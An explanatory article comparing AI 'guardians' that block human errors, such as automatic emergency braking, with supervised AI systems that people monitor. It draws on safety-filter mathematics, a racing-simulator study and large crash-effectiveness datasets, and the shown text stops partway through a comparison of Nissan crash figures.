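# Should AI block human mistakes or act under human supervision?

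## What are the two designs?

A person and an AI system can share a task in two obvious ways. The person can do the work while the AI watches for dangerous mistakes and stops them, or the AI can do the work while the person watches and stops the AI. Cars have used both designs on public roads for years. Automatic emergency braking is a familiar example of the first, and the second is familiar from the automatic steering and cruise control that carmakers sell together for long motorway trips. The same choice now comes up in cockpits and hospitals, and in offices where AI programs send emails, edit code and make payments.

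The same drive home can illustrate both designs. A woman is driving along a dual carriageway at dusk when a van ahead of her stops suddenly. In the first design, she has been steering and working the pedals the whole way, and her car has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts a collision and the driver has not reacted. On most of her drives, the system does nothing. She is a careful driver, but she is checking her mirror when the van stops. An alarm sounds, the car starts to brake, and a second later she brakes too.

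In the second version she has switched on partial automation, which steers and controls speed continuously but requires the driver to watch the road. On most evenings the car would slow for the van by itself. This time its sensors do not detect the van, and the car holds its speed. Avoiding a crash now depends on whether she is looking, whether she realises in time that the car won't brake, and how fast she presses the pedal. The road and the van are the same as in the first version, but she now has to catch the machine's mistake instead of the machine catching hers.

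In the first design, a person does the task and the AI acts as a **guardian**, stepping in only to block or correct a dangerous action. In the second, the AI is a **supervised doer** that carries out the task itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it.

### Who acts and who can block

Two further arrangements are possible, because people also check people and machines also check machines.

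| Who acts | Who can block | On the road | In the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A learner drives, and the instructor has a second brake pedal | A clerk enters a payment, and a manager has to release it |
| Person | AI (guardian) | A driver steers and brakes, with AEB behind her | An employee sends an email, and a program holds it back because it contains patient records |
| AI | Person (supervised doer) | The car steers and keeps its distance, and the driver watches | An AI extracts figures from research papers, and a researcher checks them |
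| AI | AI | A driverless car carries a second, separate collision-avoidance system | An AI agent writes database commands, and another program refuses any that would delete records |

*AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) describes existing software that matches the research example in the third row. A language model extracts data from a study, gives its source for each item and jumps to the relevant passage, so that a researcher can validate every data point. This supervision is much easier than the driver's, because the researcher can take as long as she likes over each figure and nothing bad happens while she thinks. The driver has to keep up with a continuous stream of actions. Much of what goes wrong with supervision on the road comes from this time pressure, so it matters how far a given office task involves it too.

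A single machine can also combine several of these arrangements. Safety Sense 4.0, the driver-assistance package that Toyota (2026) described in February, includes emergency braking, a lane-departure alert that applies some steering force, adaptive cruise control, and a function that keeps the car centred in its lane. When the last two are on, the car is a supervised doer, and emergency braking still backs up both the car and the driver. Comparisons of the two designs' crash records should therefore account for the fact that cars with partial automation usually have a guardian as well.

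### Warning, blocking and correcting

Guardians differ in how much they can intervene. The weakest just beeps or flashes a warning, so it prevents harm only when the person notices, understands and reacts in time. A stronger guardian can block the dangerous action, whatever the person does next. The strongest corrects the person's action by replacing it with its own.

A **veto** is the power to stop an action without choosing what happens instead. In an office a veto is often enough, since an email that the program holds back stays in the outbox. But a moving car keeps going even if a computer cancels the driver's steering, so a guardian on the road also needs a **fallback action**, a safe action that replaces the blocked one, usually braking. Toyota's package includes all the grades of intervention. Its pre-collision system may warn, brake or do both, and its lane system sounds an alert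 and adds a slight steering force. In the small print, Toyota says only that the pre-collision system should help reduce speed and damage "in certain frontal collisions".

The further a guardian goes in correcting, the more it looks like a doer. In an early test described in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI Releases Video Showing First Demonstration of Guardian and Chauffeur*, the car took over the driving to steer around debris that the driver could not see, and it kept control until the driver was able to take it back.

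SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard behind the well-known "levels" of automation, draws the line by duration. Its six levels, from 0 to 5, cover systems that perform part or all of the driving "on a sustained basis". Emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes only for a moment and leaves the driver's role as it was. (The popular chart of the levels is less strict: SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists emergency braking as an example of Level 0.)

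Only two of the levels matter much for the comparison. Level 2 is partial automation, the supervised doer of the second story. Level 4 is driverless operation within set limits, such as one city or good weather, and no person has to watch. According to the chart, the person is driving at Level 2 "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", because the levels describe the person's duties, not who is turning the wheel. By the SAE definition, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running still has the role of driver, so the label "Level 2" is not evidence that drivers do what they are supposed to do.

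### Guardian and Chauffeur

The name "guardian" comes from Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's laboratory in Silicon Valley. From its first year, the institute ran two programmes, Guardian to help a human driver and Chauffeur to replace one. In *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017), Gill Pratt, who led the institute, said that both used basically the same perception and planning software, but that Chauffeur was engaged for the whole of an autonomous drive and Guardian only when needed. He counted anti-lock brakes, stability control and emergency braking as early Guardians.

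By 2019 most of the effort was going into Guardian, and Pratt gave his reasons in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019). He said that replacing the driver was harder than the public thought. A machine would have to understand a policeman waving a car to a stop at a green light, and recognize when a pedestrian is about to step out. People might also take a long time to accept the deaths that driverless cars would still cause. He argued that there was a moral obligation to use the technology to save as many lives as possible, as soon as possible. Two years earlier he had also said it would take decades before a significant share of American cars could drive themselves. Toyota sells cars to people who like driving them, and the same 2019 talk promoted a new sports car, but the argument about time does not depend on Toyota's motives.

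Pratt modeled how Guardian should feel on the modern fighter jet. When the pilot moves the stick, a flight control system translates what the pilot wants into movements that keep the plane stable and within safe limits. In a car, the driver would feel entirely in control most of the time, but near those limits the system would begin to nudge the car back. Pratt stressed that control would be blended between human and machine, rather than switched from one to the other.

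The analogy leaves out a difficulty, which his colleague Ryan Eustice conceded in Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy*. A jet's envelope depends mostly on the jet's own dynamics, but a car's also depends on the road, and on where the other cars and pedestrians are and what they will do next. A guardian therefore needs much of the perception and prediction that a driverless car needs. It doesn't have to be right all the time, though, because somebody is still driving if Guardian misses a hazard.

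Toyota's Guardian and Chauffeur differ slightly from the two designs compared here, because a finished Chauffeur has no supervisor. Pratt wrote for Toyota in December 2019 that the goal was a vehicle that drives "ultimately without human oversight or fallback responsibility". (In a 2017 talk he described Chauffeur as running from Level 2 to Level 5, though the institute's own summary of the talk gives Levels 4 and 5.) The supervised doer falls between Guardian and Chauffeur, and Pratt distrusted it. A Level 2 driver may get only a second or two of warning, and he worried that drivers would come to trust the system over many trouble-free miles and be less ready for a handover the rarer handovers became. His 2019 talk also described a version of the table's fourth row. Toyota planned to put Guardian on its e-Palette shuttles as a "redundant check" on whatever Chauffeur system an operator installed,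 from Toyota or anyone else.

Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Guardian was due on the road in the early 2020s and that Toyota would offer it to rivals. A Toyota white paper (2022) still presented it as the nearer-term priority of the two. As of late 2026, Toyota does not appear to have sold a car with a system called Guardian. Parts of the idea are in Safety Sense, and the research continues under other labels, including the one in Toyota Research Institute's *Human-Centric Intelligent Driving*. Avinash Balachandran, a vice president of the institute, still argued for assisting drivers over replacing them in MOVEMNT's *Human centred AI and the importance of a user led autonomous* (2026).

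Toyota has given at least part of the Chauffeur role to a partner. On 30 October Toyota (2026) announced that it would build electric cars for the robotaxi company Waymo, equipped with Waymo's driverless system, with first tests in Japan in 2027. Pratt correctly predicted in 2017 that driverless cars would be running in particular places within a decade. Customers have not seen the full Guardian, which was meant to come first.

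### The worry about supervision

Pratt's doubts about Level 2 had a long history. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) looked at control rooms in the process industries, where computers ran the plant and operators stayed on in case something went wrong. She wrote that designers considered operators unreliable, so they automated everything they could and left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks were watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

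Automation makes a person worse at both monitoring the machine and taking over from it. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Judging the machine's decisions is just as hard. The company installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, so the operator cannot check its reasoning as it runs and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Human judgement that was not good enough to make the decision is a poor basis for accepting it. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge wrote. Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and the operator usually has to step in when the plant is behaving strangely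 and needs more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need help, may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's short conceptual paper relies on other people's experiments and reports no measurements of its own. Its argument is also weaker when the operator has time to think. Bainbridge accepted that a person can shut a process down by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Much office work allows that delay, but driving on a motorway does not.

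The same paper also discusses the reverse arrangement, in which machines counteract human error, using anything from simple interlocks to elaborate computer checks. Bainbridge advised that, unless steps must follow a fixed order, such a machine should check the effects of a person's actions rather than the method, since there may be several good ways to reach the same result. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) works this way, responding to a closing gap whatever the driver was trying to do. A guardian also gives the tedious job of watching to the machine, which does not get bored. But one of Bainbridge's questions still applies, because a driver may not notice that a guardian has stopped working until it is needed.

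### In the loop, and what to measure

In machine learning, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) draw a similar contrast in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*. They object to calling almost any system with a person in it "human-in-the-loop". They want to keep that term for systems in which the AI makes the decisions and people correct or guide it, as when viewers' feedback adjusts a video recommender. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI assists. In their example, a physician who could treat the patient without the AI prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury. The AI points out that the patient is diabetic, and the physician either changes the prescription or explains that treating the pain takes priority.

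A supervised doer roughly corresponds to a human-in-the-loop system in this sense, and a guardian to an AI-in-the-loop system. The match is loose partly because the physician's AI can only advise, which makes it the weakest kind of guardian, and because the people in many human-in-the-loop systems only label data and cannot stop the system. Natarajan and colleagues also put collision avoidance and adaptive cruise control in the same class, as aids to a human driver in city traffic. That grouping misses the difference between a guardian and a doer, since collision avoidance acts rarely and adaptive cruise control acts all the time.

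Their claims about evaluation are better supported. A score for the AI component alone, such as its accuracy, does not show whether the person and the AI together do better than the person did before. Three measures come closer to showing this.

**Harm prevented** is the harm that would have occurred if the person had done the task alone, minus the harm that occurs with the AI in place. For a supervised doer, the second amount must include harm from the AI's mistakes that the person failed to stop.

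A **needless intervention** is one made when there was no danger, or when the person would have avoided it in time. The second case is hard to identify because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what the driver would have done. A **missed intervention** is a failure to step in when harm was coming. Under the other design, the driver can make the same errors by taking the wheel when the car was driving safely, or by failing to take it when the car was not.

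The last measure is the **effect on the person**: whether she keeps paying attention, could still do the task unaided, and leaves the system on. Toyota lets drivers turn its features on and off from a dashboard menu, and a driver who switches off a guardian after too many false alarms loses its protection.

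## How does a guardian decide when to step in?

A guardian must brake early enough to prevent a crash, but not so early that it gets in the way of a driver who would have coped. Engineers handle this with a **safety filter**, the part of a control system that checks each intended action and changes only those that would lead to danger.

### A monitor, a fallback and a rule

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) divides a safety filter into three parts. A monitor scores how close an intended action would bring the system to danger. A fallback action can replace the intended one, and an intervention rule determines when it does.

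The monitor has to look ahead because an action can make a later crash unavoidable without causing immediate harm. In Bajcsy and Fisac's example, a car is approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating does not cause a collision straight away, but a moment later the car may be going too fast for braking to prevent one. The monitor therefore bases its score on whether the fallback would still work in the situation the action would lead to.

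The simplest rule lets the person's action pass if the fallback could still keep things safe afterwards, and otherwise applies the fallback:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{person}} & \text{if } \Delta(x,\,u_{\text{person}})\ge 0\\[2pt] u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ stands for the current positions and speeds of the car and everything near it, $u_{\text{person}}$ for the driver's steering and pedal inputs, and $u$ for what the car actually does. The monitor's score, $\Delta$, is negative if the fallback would no longer be enough after the driver's action.

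The driver from the first section is checking her mirror when the van ahead stops. She has full control as long as the car could hold its speed for another tenth of a second and still stop in time by braking as hard as it can. Once that wait would make it too late to stop, the car brakes fully, at the last moment when braking still works.

For a given fallback, this rule leaves the driver in full control for as long as possible, then takes all control from her at once. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a last-resort filter and argues that its sudden takeovers can surprise and confuse a driver, partly because the fallback takes no account of what she was trying to do.

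### The closest safe action

A gentler rule makes the smallest change to the driver's action that keeps the car safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the mathematics with cars in view, and engineers have since used it on walking robots and drones. Many times a second, the filter solves a small minimisation problem:

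$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \lVert u-u_{\text{person}}\rVert^{2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The set $U$ contains every action the car can physically take. The car carries out $u^{*}$, the action in $U$ that meets the condition on the right and differs least from the driver's action, $u_{\text{person}}$. The double bars denote the size of the difference. Without the condition, $u^{*}$ would always be the driver's own action.

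That condition is the control-barrier constraint. The function $h(x)$ is a safety margin, which is positive in safe situations, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. Its rate of change, $\dot h(x,u)$, is how fast the margin grows or shrinks if the car does $u$, and calculating it requires a model of how the car moves. The positive number $\alpha$ sets how fast the margin may shrink. Because $\alpha$ multiplies $h$, the permitted rate falls with the margin and reaches zero at the edge, so the car can approach the edge but not cross it.

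For example, suppose a driver is approaching a stationary van, and full braking acts at once and slows her car by 8 m/s every second. Let the margin $h$ be her distance to the van minus the distance she needs to stop. At a steady 30 m/s the margin shrinks by 30 metres every second, so with $\alpha$ set to 1 per second, she needs at least 30 metres of margin to hold her speed. At the same speed, the filter requires half of full braking when the margin is 15 metres and full braking when it is zero. If she is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing.

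The last-resort filter would have done nothing until the margin reached zero, whereas the smoother filter starts earlier and corrects less at a time. $\alpha$ controls this trade-off. With $\alpha$ at 2, the driver could hold 30 m/s until only 15 metres of margin remained. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for industrial systems built around this kind of adjustment, because a common family of existing filters typically intervenes only at the edge of the safe region.

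The simplest version uses a single constant $\alpha$, as in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) allows any steadily increasing function of the margin that is zero when the margin is zero. It also shows that the constraint makes the filter steer the system back into the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly out.

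*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies finding a valid $h$ as the main difficulty of the method. A valid $h$ must guarantee that some action within the car's abilities always satisfies the constraint. The plain distance to the van does not guarantee this, because a car one metre behind it at 30 m/s still has a positive distance but cannot avoid the crash. This difficulty is one reason many filters start from a known fallback manoeuvre and use it to work out which situations are safe.

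A guardian can also soften its intervention by blending the two actions. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that carries out a weighted average of the intended action and the safe one, with more weight on the safe one as the risk rises. This resembles the blended control that Pratt wanted for Toyota's Guardian, but Cao and colleagues designed it for machines that learn by trial and error, and did not test it with people. On the road, an average of two good manoeuvres can be a bad one. If the driver is swerving left around the van and the fallback is to swerve right, an equal blend steers the car straight towards the van.

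### What the guarantee covers

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem about safety filters for AI systems that interact with people. If the monitor gives the starting situation a passing score, meaning that the fallback would keep things safe from there, the system never enters a failure state. This holds whatever actions the filter is given to check, and whatever the people around the system do within the range that the designers modelled.

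The fallback works when the system starts. The filter allows an intended action only if the fallback would still work afterwards. Otherwise, it applies the fallback, which is assumed to keep the system safe. Either way, the fallback still works at the start of the next step, so the same reasoning applies for as long as the system runs.

In their paper, the filter checks an AI's actions, and people are part of the AI's surroundings. A guardian checks a person's actions, but the same reasoning applies because it doesn't depend on who or what chooses the intended actions. It holds whatever the driver does with the wheel and pedals, as long as pedestrians and other drivers behave within the modelled range.

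The safety guarantee depends on four assumptions, and each can fail on an ordinary road. One is that the car starts out in a safe state. If it is travelling at 30 m/s when its sensors first detect a stationary van 20 metres ahead, no braking can prevent the crash. Another is that the fallback works as well as the designers assumed. At the same speed, a guardian designed around braking at 8 m/s² will start braking more than 50 metres too late if a wet road allows only 4 m/s².

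The model of the car and its surroundings also has to be correct. Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle*, compared four models of a car's motion and found that the three simpler ones gave the wrong moment to start steering under some conditions. As far as they knew, commercial systems used no model more advanced than these three. The theorem also covers only states that the AI classes as failures. Unlike a car, which can detect a collision, a chatbot may have no way to detect that it has hurt somebody.

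Finally, the guarantee holds only if the people nearby behave within the modelled range, and the designers choose how wide to make that range. If they allow for everything a pedestrian could do, the car has to drive very slowly past every pavement, but if they allow only for sensible behaviour, the guarantee lapses when somebody does something foolish. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, made such a choice for a hypothetical collision-avoidance system. Since a pedestrian needs about a metre to stop, they let the system react only once she was within a metre of the car, measured sideways. That avoids many false alarms but leaves the system less time to react when she does not stop.

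Many newer filters learn their monitor and fallback from data because nobody can calculate them exactly for a complicated system. Bajcsy and Fisac concede that this will probably limit such filters to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare disasters remain possible even if all four assumptions seem to hold. In 2024 they proposed extending the method to chatbots, where the monitor would have to predict what a person might do with an answer, but they had not yet built such a filter.

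### Braking while there is still a way round

Even a perfect filter can intervene needlessly, because the fallback is rarely the only way to avoid harm. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary van covers 9 metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes engage. Braking at 8 m/s² then takes another 56 metres, so the car needs about 65 metres to stop. But a driver who swerves needs to move only about 2 metres sideways, which at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes 0.9 seconds, or about 27 metres of travel.

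| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve 2 m | Stretch where only swerving works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 19 m | 13 m | 5 m, or 0.3 seconds |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 65 m | 27 m | 38 m, or 1.3 seconds |

The gap between the last point where a driver can brake and the last point where she can swerve grows with speed, because stopping distance rises roughly with the square of speed while swerving distance rises only in proportion to it. A guardian that brakes early enough to stop must therefore act while a good driver could still swerve. At town speeds it brakes a third of a second before she would have to swerve, so it rarely pre-empts her by much. On a motorway it brakes more than a second before she has to act.

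These figures slightly overstate what the driver can do, because the swerving distance includes no reaction time and a swerve requires an empty lane beside her. Esquer and colleagues simulated a full lane change, with limits on how far and how fast the driver could turn the wheel, and reached similar conclusions. Below 30 km/h, braking could be left until later than steering. For a full-width obstacle, steering could be left until later from about 60 km/h. At that speed, a driver approaching a stationary car had to start steering 16.8 metres away or braking 18.2 metres away. The problem also arises mostly with stopped or very slow traffic. If the van is doing 25 m/s and the car 30, the car only has to lose 5 m/s, and it can do that by braking with about 3 metres of extra gap.

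A guardian that brakes at 65 metres prevents the crash but also interrupts every driver who was about to pull out. If it waits until 27 metres, it never brakes while the driver could still swerve, but it can only reduce the impact speed from 30 m/s to about 25.

Kovaceva and colleagues describe three triggers that designers use. Some systems act when the time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, falls below a threshold. Others act just before the crash becomes unavoidable. A third kind acts when the driver can no longer avoid the crash comfortably. The reasoning is that a driver who still has an easy way out may find an intervention a nuisance, while one who would need a violent manoeuvre has probably missed the danger.

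At high speed, the comfort trigger does not remove the conflict. If a comfortable swerve means accelerating sideways at 2 m/s², the driver in the example can still swerve comfortably about 42 metres from the van, well past the point where braking alone could have stopped the car. If the guardian waited until then and could only brake, the car would hit the van at about 19 m/s. To avoid the crash, the guardian would also need to steer, which requires much more knowledge of the surroundings. Esquer and colleagues consider a more modest kind of steering assistance, in which the driver chooses to dodge the obstacle and the system then helps her follow the best path around it.

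Designers therefore have to weigh preventing more crashes against interrupting more drivers who did not need help, and these interruptions cause further problems once drivers lose patience with the system.

### Eighty-three drivers at Silverstone

Oh and colleagues tested how the two kinds of filter feel to drivers. Fisac and four researchers from Toyota Research Institute, which paid for part of the work, co-wrote the study. Participants drove a powerful BMW around the Silverstone circuit in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, with a slower Mazda to overtake. Few were experts, and the average participant had ordinary driving experience and little or no racing experience.

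The researchers did not give the filter any equations for the car's motion. Instead, a neural network learned from three weeks of simulated driving, in which the training procedure deliberately put the car into dangerous situations. It learned to estimate $V(x)$, the smallest distance to the edge of the track or to another car that would occur if the car drove as safely as possible from situation $x$. It also learned $Q(x,u)$, the same distance if the car first does $u$. The smooth filter then picked the action closest to the driver's that satisfied

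$$Q(x,u)\ \ge\ \gamma\,V(x)$$

with $\gamma$ set to 0.7. In other words, no single action could use up more than 30% of the remaining safety margin. This is a control-barrier constraint for a system that moves in short steps, and $\gamma$ corresponds to $1-\alpha$.

Oh and colleagues prove that, if $V$ and $Q$ are exact, some permitted action always exists and the car never leaves the safe set. The network's estimates were not exact, and the filter did not keep the car safe enough when it searched all possible actions for the closest safe one. The researchers therefore restricted the search to actions on a line between the driver's input and the learned fallback. This worked much better, but it departs from the theory.

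Each participant drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in one of three conditions, then another five minutes without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had a last-resort filter using the same learned estimates, and 25 had no filter. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance, so that any effect of expecting help would be present in all three groups. Arrows on the screen showed when and how much a filter was changing the driver's input.

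With the smooth filter, drivers had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The collision result was weaker because the researchers had not trained the filter against an opponent who was trying to cause a crash. A filter that allowed for such an opponent would never let the driver overtake, so they modelled a narrower range of human behaviour and gave up the guarantee against collisions.

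The smooth filter was active for 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the last-resort filter, but its changes were much smaller, averaging 0.184 on the study's scale compared with 0.305. Drivers apparently minded the size of an intervention more than its frequency, since those with the smooth filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control. They were also more satisfied than drivers with the last-resort filter or no filter.

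How much a filter changed the driver's input is weak evidence by itself, because the smooth filter works by minimising that change. The drivers' own ratings are better evidence, but they don't quite show that the smooth filter left the sense of control intact. Unassisted drivers rated their control highest on average, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss. There was also a hint of over-reliance. In the final session without help, both groups that had used a filter became slower while the unassisted group kept improving, but the differences were not significant.

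The setting probably favoured the filter too. A novice in a racing car is near the limit much of the time and can see that she needs help. A commuter may drive for months without needing any, so an intervention on her way to work is much more likely to seem unnecessary. The simulator also did not move, so nobody in the study felt the car brake.

### What the guardian has to know

The racing filter had no model of what the driver wanted. It kept her on the track whether she was trying to overtake, set a fast lap or just get round the circuit. Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem likewise holds for any intended actions. This is an advantage over a supervised doer, which needs a goal before it can begin the task. A guardian does need a model of the consequences of actions: how the car will respond, what the surroundings contain, and which situations count as harm.

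People may also prefer a guardian that leaves the goal to them. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports that people controlling a robot remotely felt less in control when the assistance departed from what they intended. Collisions were fewest with a barrier filter that gave no other help with the task. Some participants preferred no assistance, while others preferred shared control with the barrier filter built in.

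A guardian that doesn't know the person's intentions can intervene needlessly. Kim and colleagues showed this in a simulated highway test, with a computer program in place of the driver. The program's own lane was clear, but the fallback was a change to another lane, and a moving car was in between. Two of the three filters changed lanes anyway, because they judged safety by whether the fallback would work almost immediately, rather than by whether the program could safely carry on. They left the program's plan unchanged only 60.8% and 67.5% of the time, though the plan was safe throughout.

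The third filter, called gatekeeper, never interfered in the same test. It simulated the program's plan for up to six seconds ahead and searched for the latest moment when switching to the fallback would still be safe. It could do this only because the driver was a program whose actions it could calculate in advance. With a person at the wheel, the guardian would have to predict what she is about to do. A filter that uses only information about the road and the car would have to treat a driver who has checked her mirror and is about to pull out the same as one who is reading a text message, if both are 50 metres from the van, in the same position and at the same speed.

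## Which design prevents more crashes?

Guardians have the better-proven safety record. Cars with automatic emergency braking run into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without it, and studies using different methods have found similar figures. Independent studies of partial automation in Nissans and BMWs found no convincing benefit beyond that of the guardians in the same cars. Tesla's own figures show a large benefit, but they do not separate the system's effect from drivers' choices about when to use it. Waymo's driverless cars have a better crash record than human drivers.

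### Ninety-eight million cars

The largest study of guardians comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, pool data. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) uses equipment records from nine carmakers, covering 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. Analysts matched these with police reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

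Counting crashes alone would be misleading, because cars with AEB are newer and their owners may drive more or less than other people. PARTS did not have mileage for each car, so it used **quasi-induced exposure**, which estimates how much a group of cars is on the road from a type of crash that the safety system should not affect. PARTS used crashes in which another vehicle hits the car from behind, since a car's own emergency brake cannot prevent them.

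For example, suppose cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 300 times, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 600 times. For cars without AEB, both counts were 900. Then:

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{300/600}{900/900}=0.5\qquad\text{effectiveness}=1-0.5=50\%$$

Having fewer cars with AEB would not change the ratio, because both of their counts would shrink by the same proportion. In practice, PARTS calculated the ratio with a regression that also adjusted for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit, the model year and other factors.

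The method works only if AEB doesn't change how often other vehicles hit the car from behind. If sudden braking raised that count from 600 to 660, the formula would give an effectiveness of 55%, so the extra crashes would look like a benefit. PARTS supports its choice by citing a separate evaluation based on mileage. A study of Nissans, described below, also measured crashes per mile and found almost the same effect for AEB.

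The table gives the reduction in the type of crash that each system is meant to prevent, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| System | Crash type | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian AEB | Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2), injury crashes only | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |
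| Lane warning | Leaving the road | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Lane warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Lane warning, keeping and centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

AEB reduces injury crashes more than crashes overall, probably because braking too late to avoid a collision still makes it less severe. The effect is smaller for fatal and serious crashes. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed for. AEB also worked less well in the dark, in bad weather and on roads that were not dry.

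AEB has improved, preventing 45.5% of these crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. (The study's summary gives a rise from 44% to 53%.) For moderate or worse injuries, the figure for the newest cars was 58.5%, reported as "nearly 60%" in PARTS's announcement, *Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury*.

The pedestrian result is much weaker, and PARTS does not explain why. One likely reason is that systems like the one in Esquer and colleagues' study wait to avoid false alarms, which leaves little time when a pedestrian steps off the pavement.

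Electronic stability control, which Pratt counted as an early Guardian, has an easier task, and Guardians seem to do best where the danger is easiest to recognise. The system compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning, and if the car starts to skid, it brakes individual wheels to bring the car back into line. Like the flight control system in Pratt's jet, it works mainly from the vehicle's own motion. Crash studies have credited it with large reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes, and the United States has required it on new cars since the 2012 model year.

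### Does continuous steering add anything?

The lane results compare a guardian with part of a supervised doer in the same set of crashes. Lane departure warning only alerts the driver. Lane keeping assistance, a guardian, steers the car back when it drifts. Lane centring steers continuously, as partial automation does.

Warnings alone had no significant effect. This fits the idea that a guardian should be able to act, but the AEB figures cannot confirm it because every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning. Cars with both the lane warning and lane keeping had 5.3% fewer road departures, and cars that also had lane centring had 4.4% fewer.

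The two confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so we can't conclude that continuous steering made the cars slightly less safe. A rough calculation from the intervals puts the effect of adding lane centring between about 5 percentage points worse and 3 points better. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the order reverses, with 10.6% for the cars with centring and 9.2% for those without.

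PARTS says the full package had the greatest and most consistent benefit, since it was the only one with a significant effect at every level of injury. But the interval for fatal and serious crashes runs from about 1% to 21%, so the data are compatible with centring adding a modest benefit, a modest harm or no effect.

They would also probably miss a benefit that occurs only while lane centring is on. PARTS knew which systems each car was built with, but not whether they were on at the time of the crash, and many drivers switch lane systems off. The control crash is also less suitable here, because crashes in which cars leave the road tend to happen on faster, more rural roads than crashes between cars.

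### Nissans, BMWs and better headlights

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have studied partial automation more directly. In 2021 HLDI examined insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property (IIHS, 2024). Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, reduced claims further.

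On the BMWs, collision warning and AEB cut these claims by 13%. Cars that also had adaptive cruise control showed a 25% reduction, and partial automation again added nothing significant. The larger reduction may not come from continuous speed control, because the BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had better AEB. It used a camera as well as radar, and on some models it worked at all speeds, while the basic version stopped working above 35 mph.

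Insurance claims include many minor knocks in car parks, which could hide a benefit on motorways. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) therefore looked at police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. It counted only crash types that partial automation might prevent, and estimated miles driven from odometer readings.

At first, ProPILOT Assist seemed to help. On motorways and similar roads, Rogues with collision warning and AEB had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with neither, and those that also had ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use partial automation and ProPILOT Assist's lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If ProPILOT Assist was causing the extra reduction, that reduction should have shrunk or disappeared on these roads.

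| Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, compared with Rogues that had only the relevant guardian | On motorways and similar roads | On roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% fewer (0 to 45) | 43% fewer (20 to 59) |
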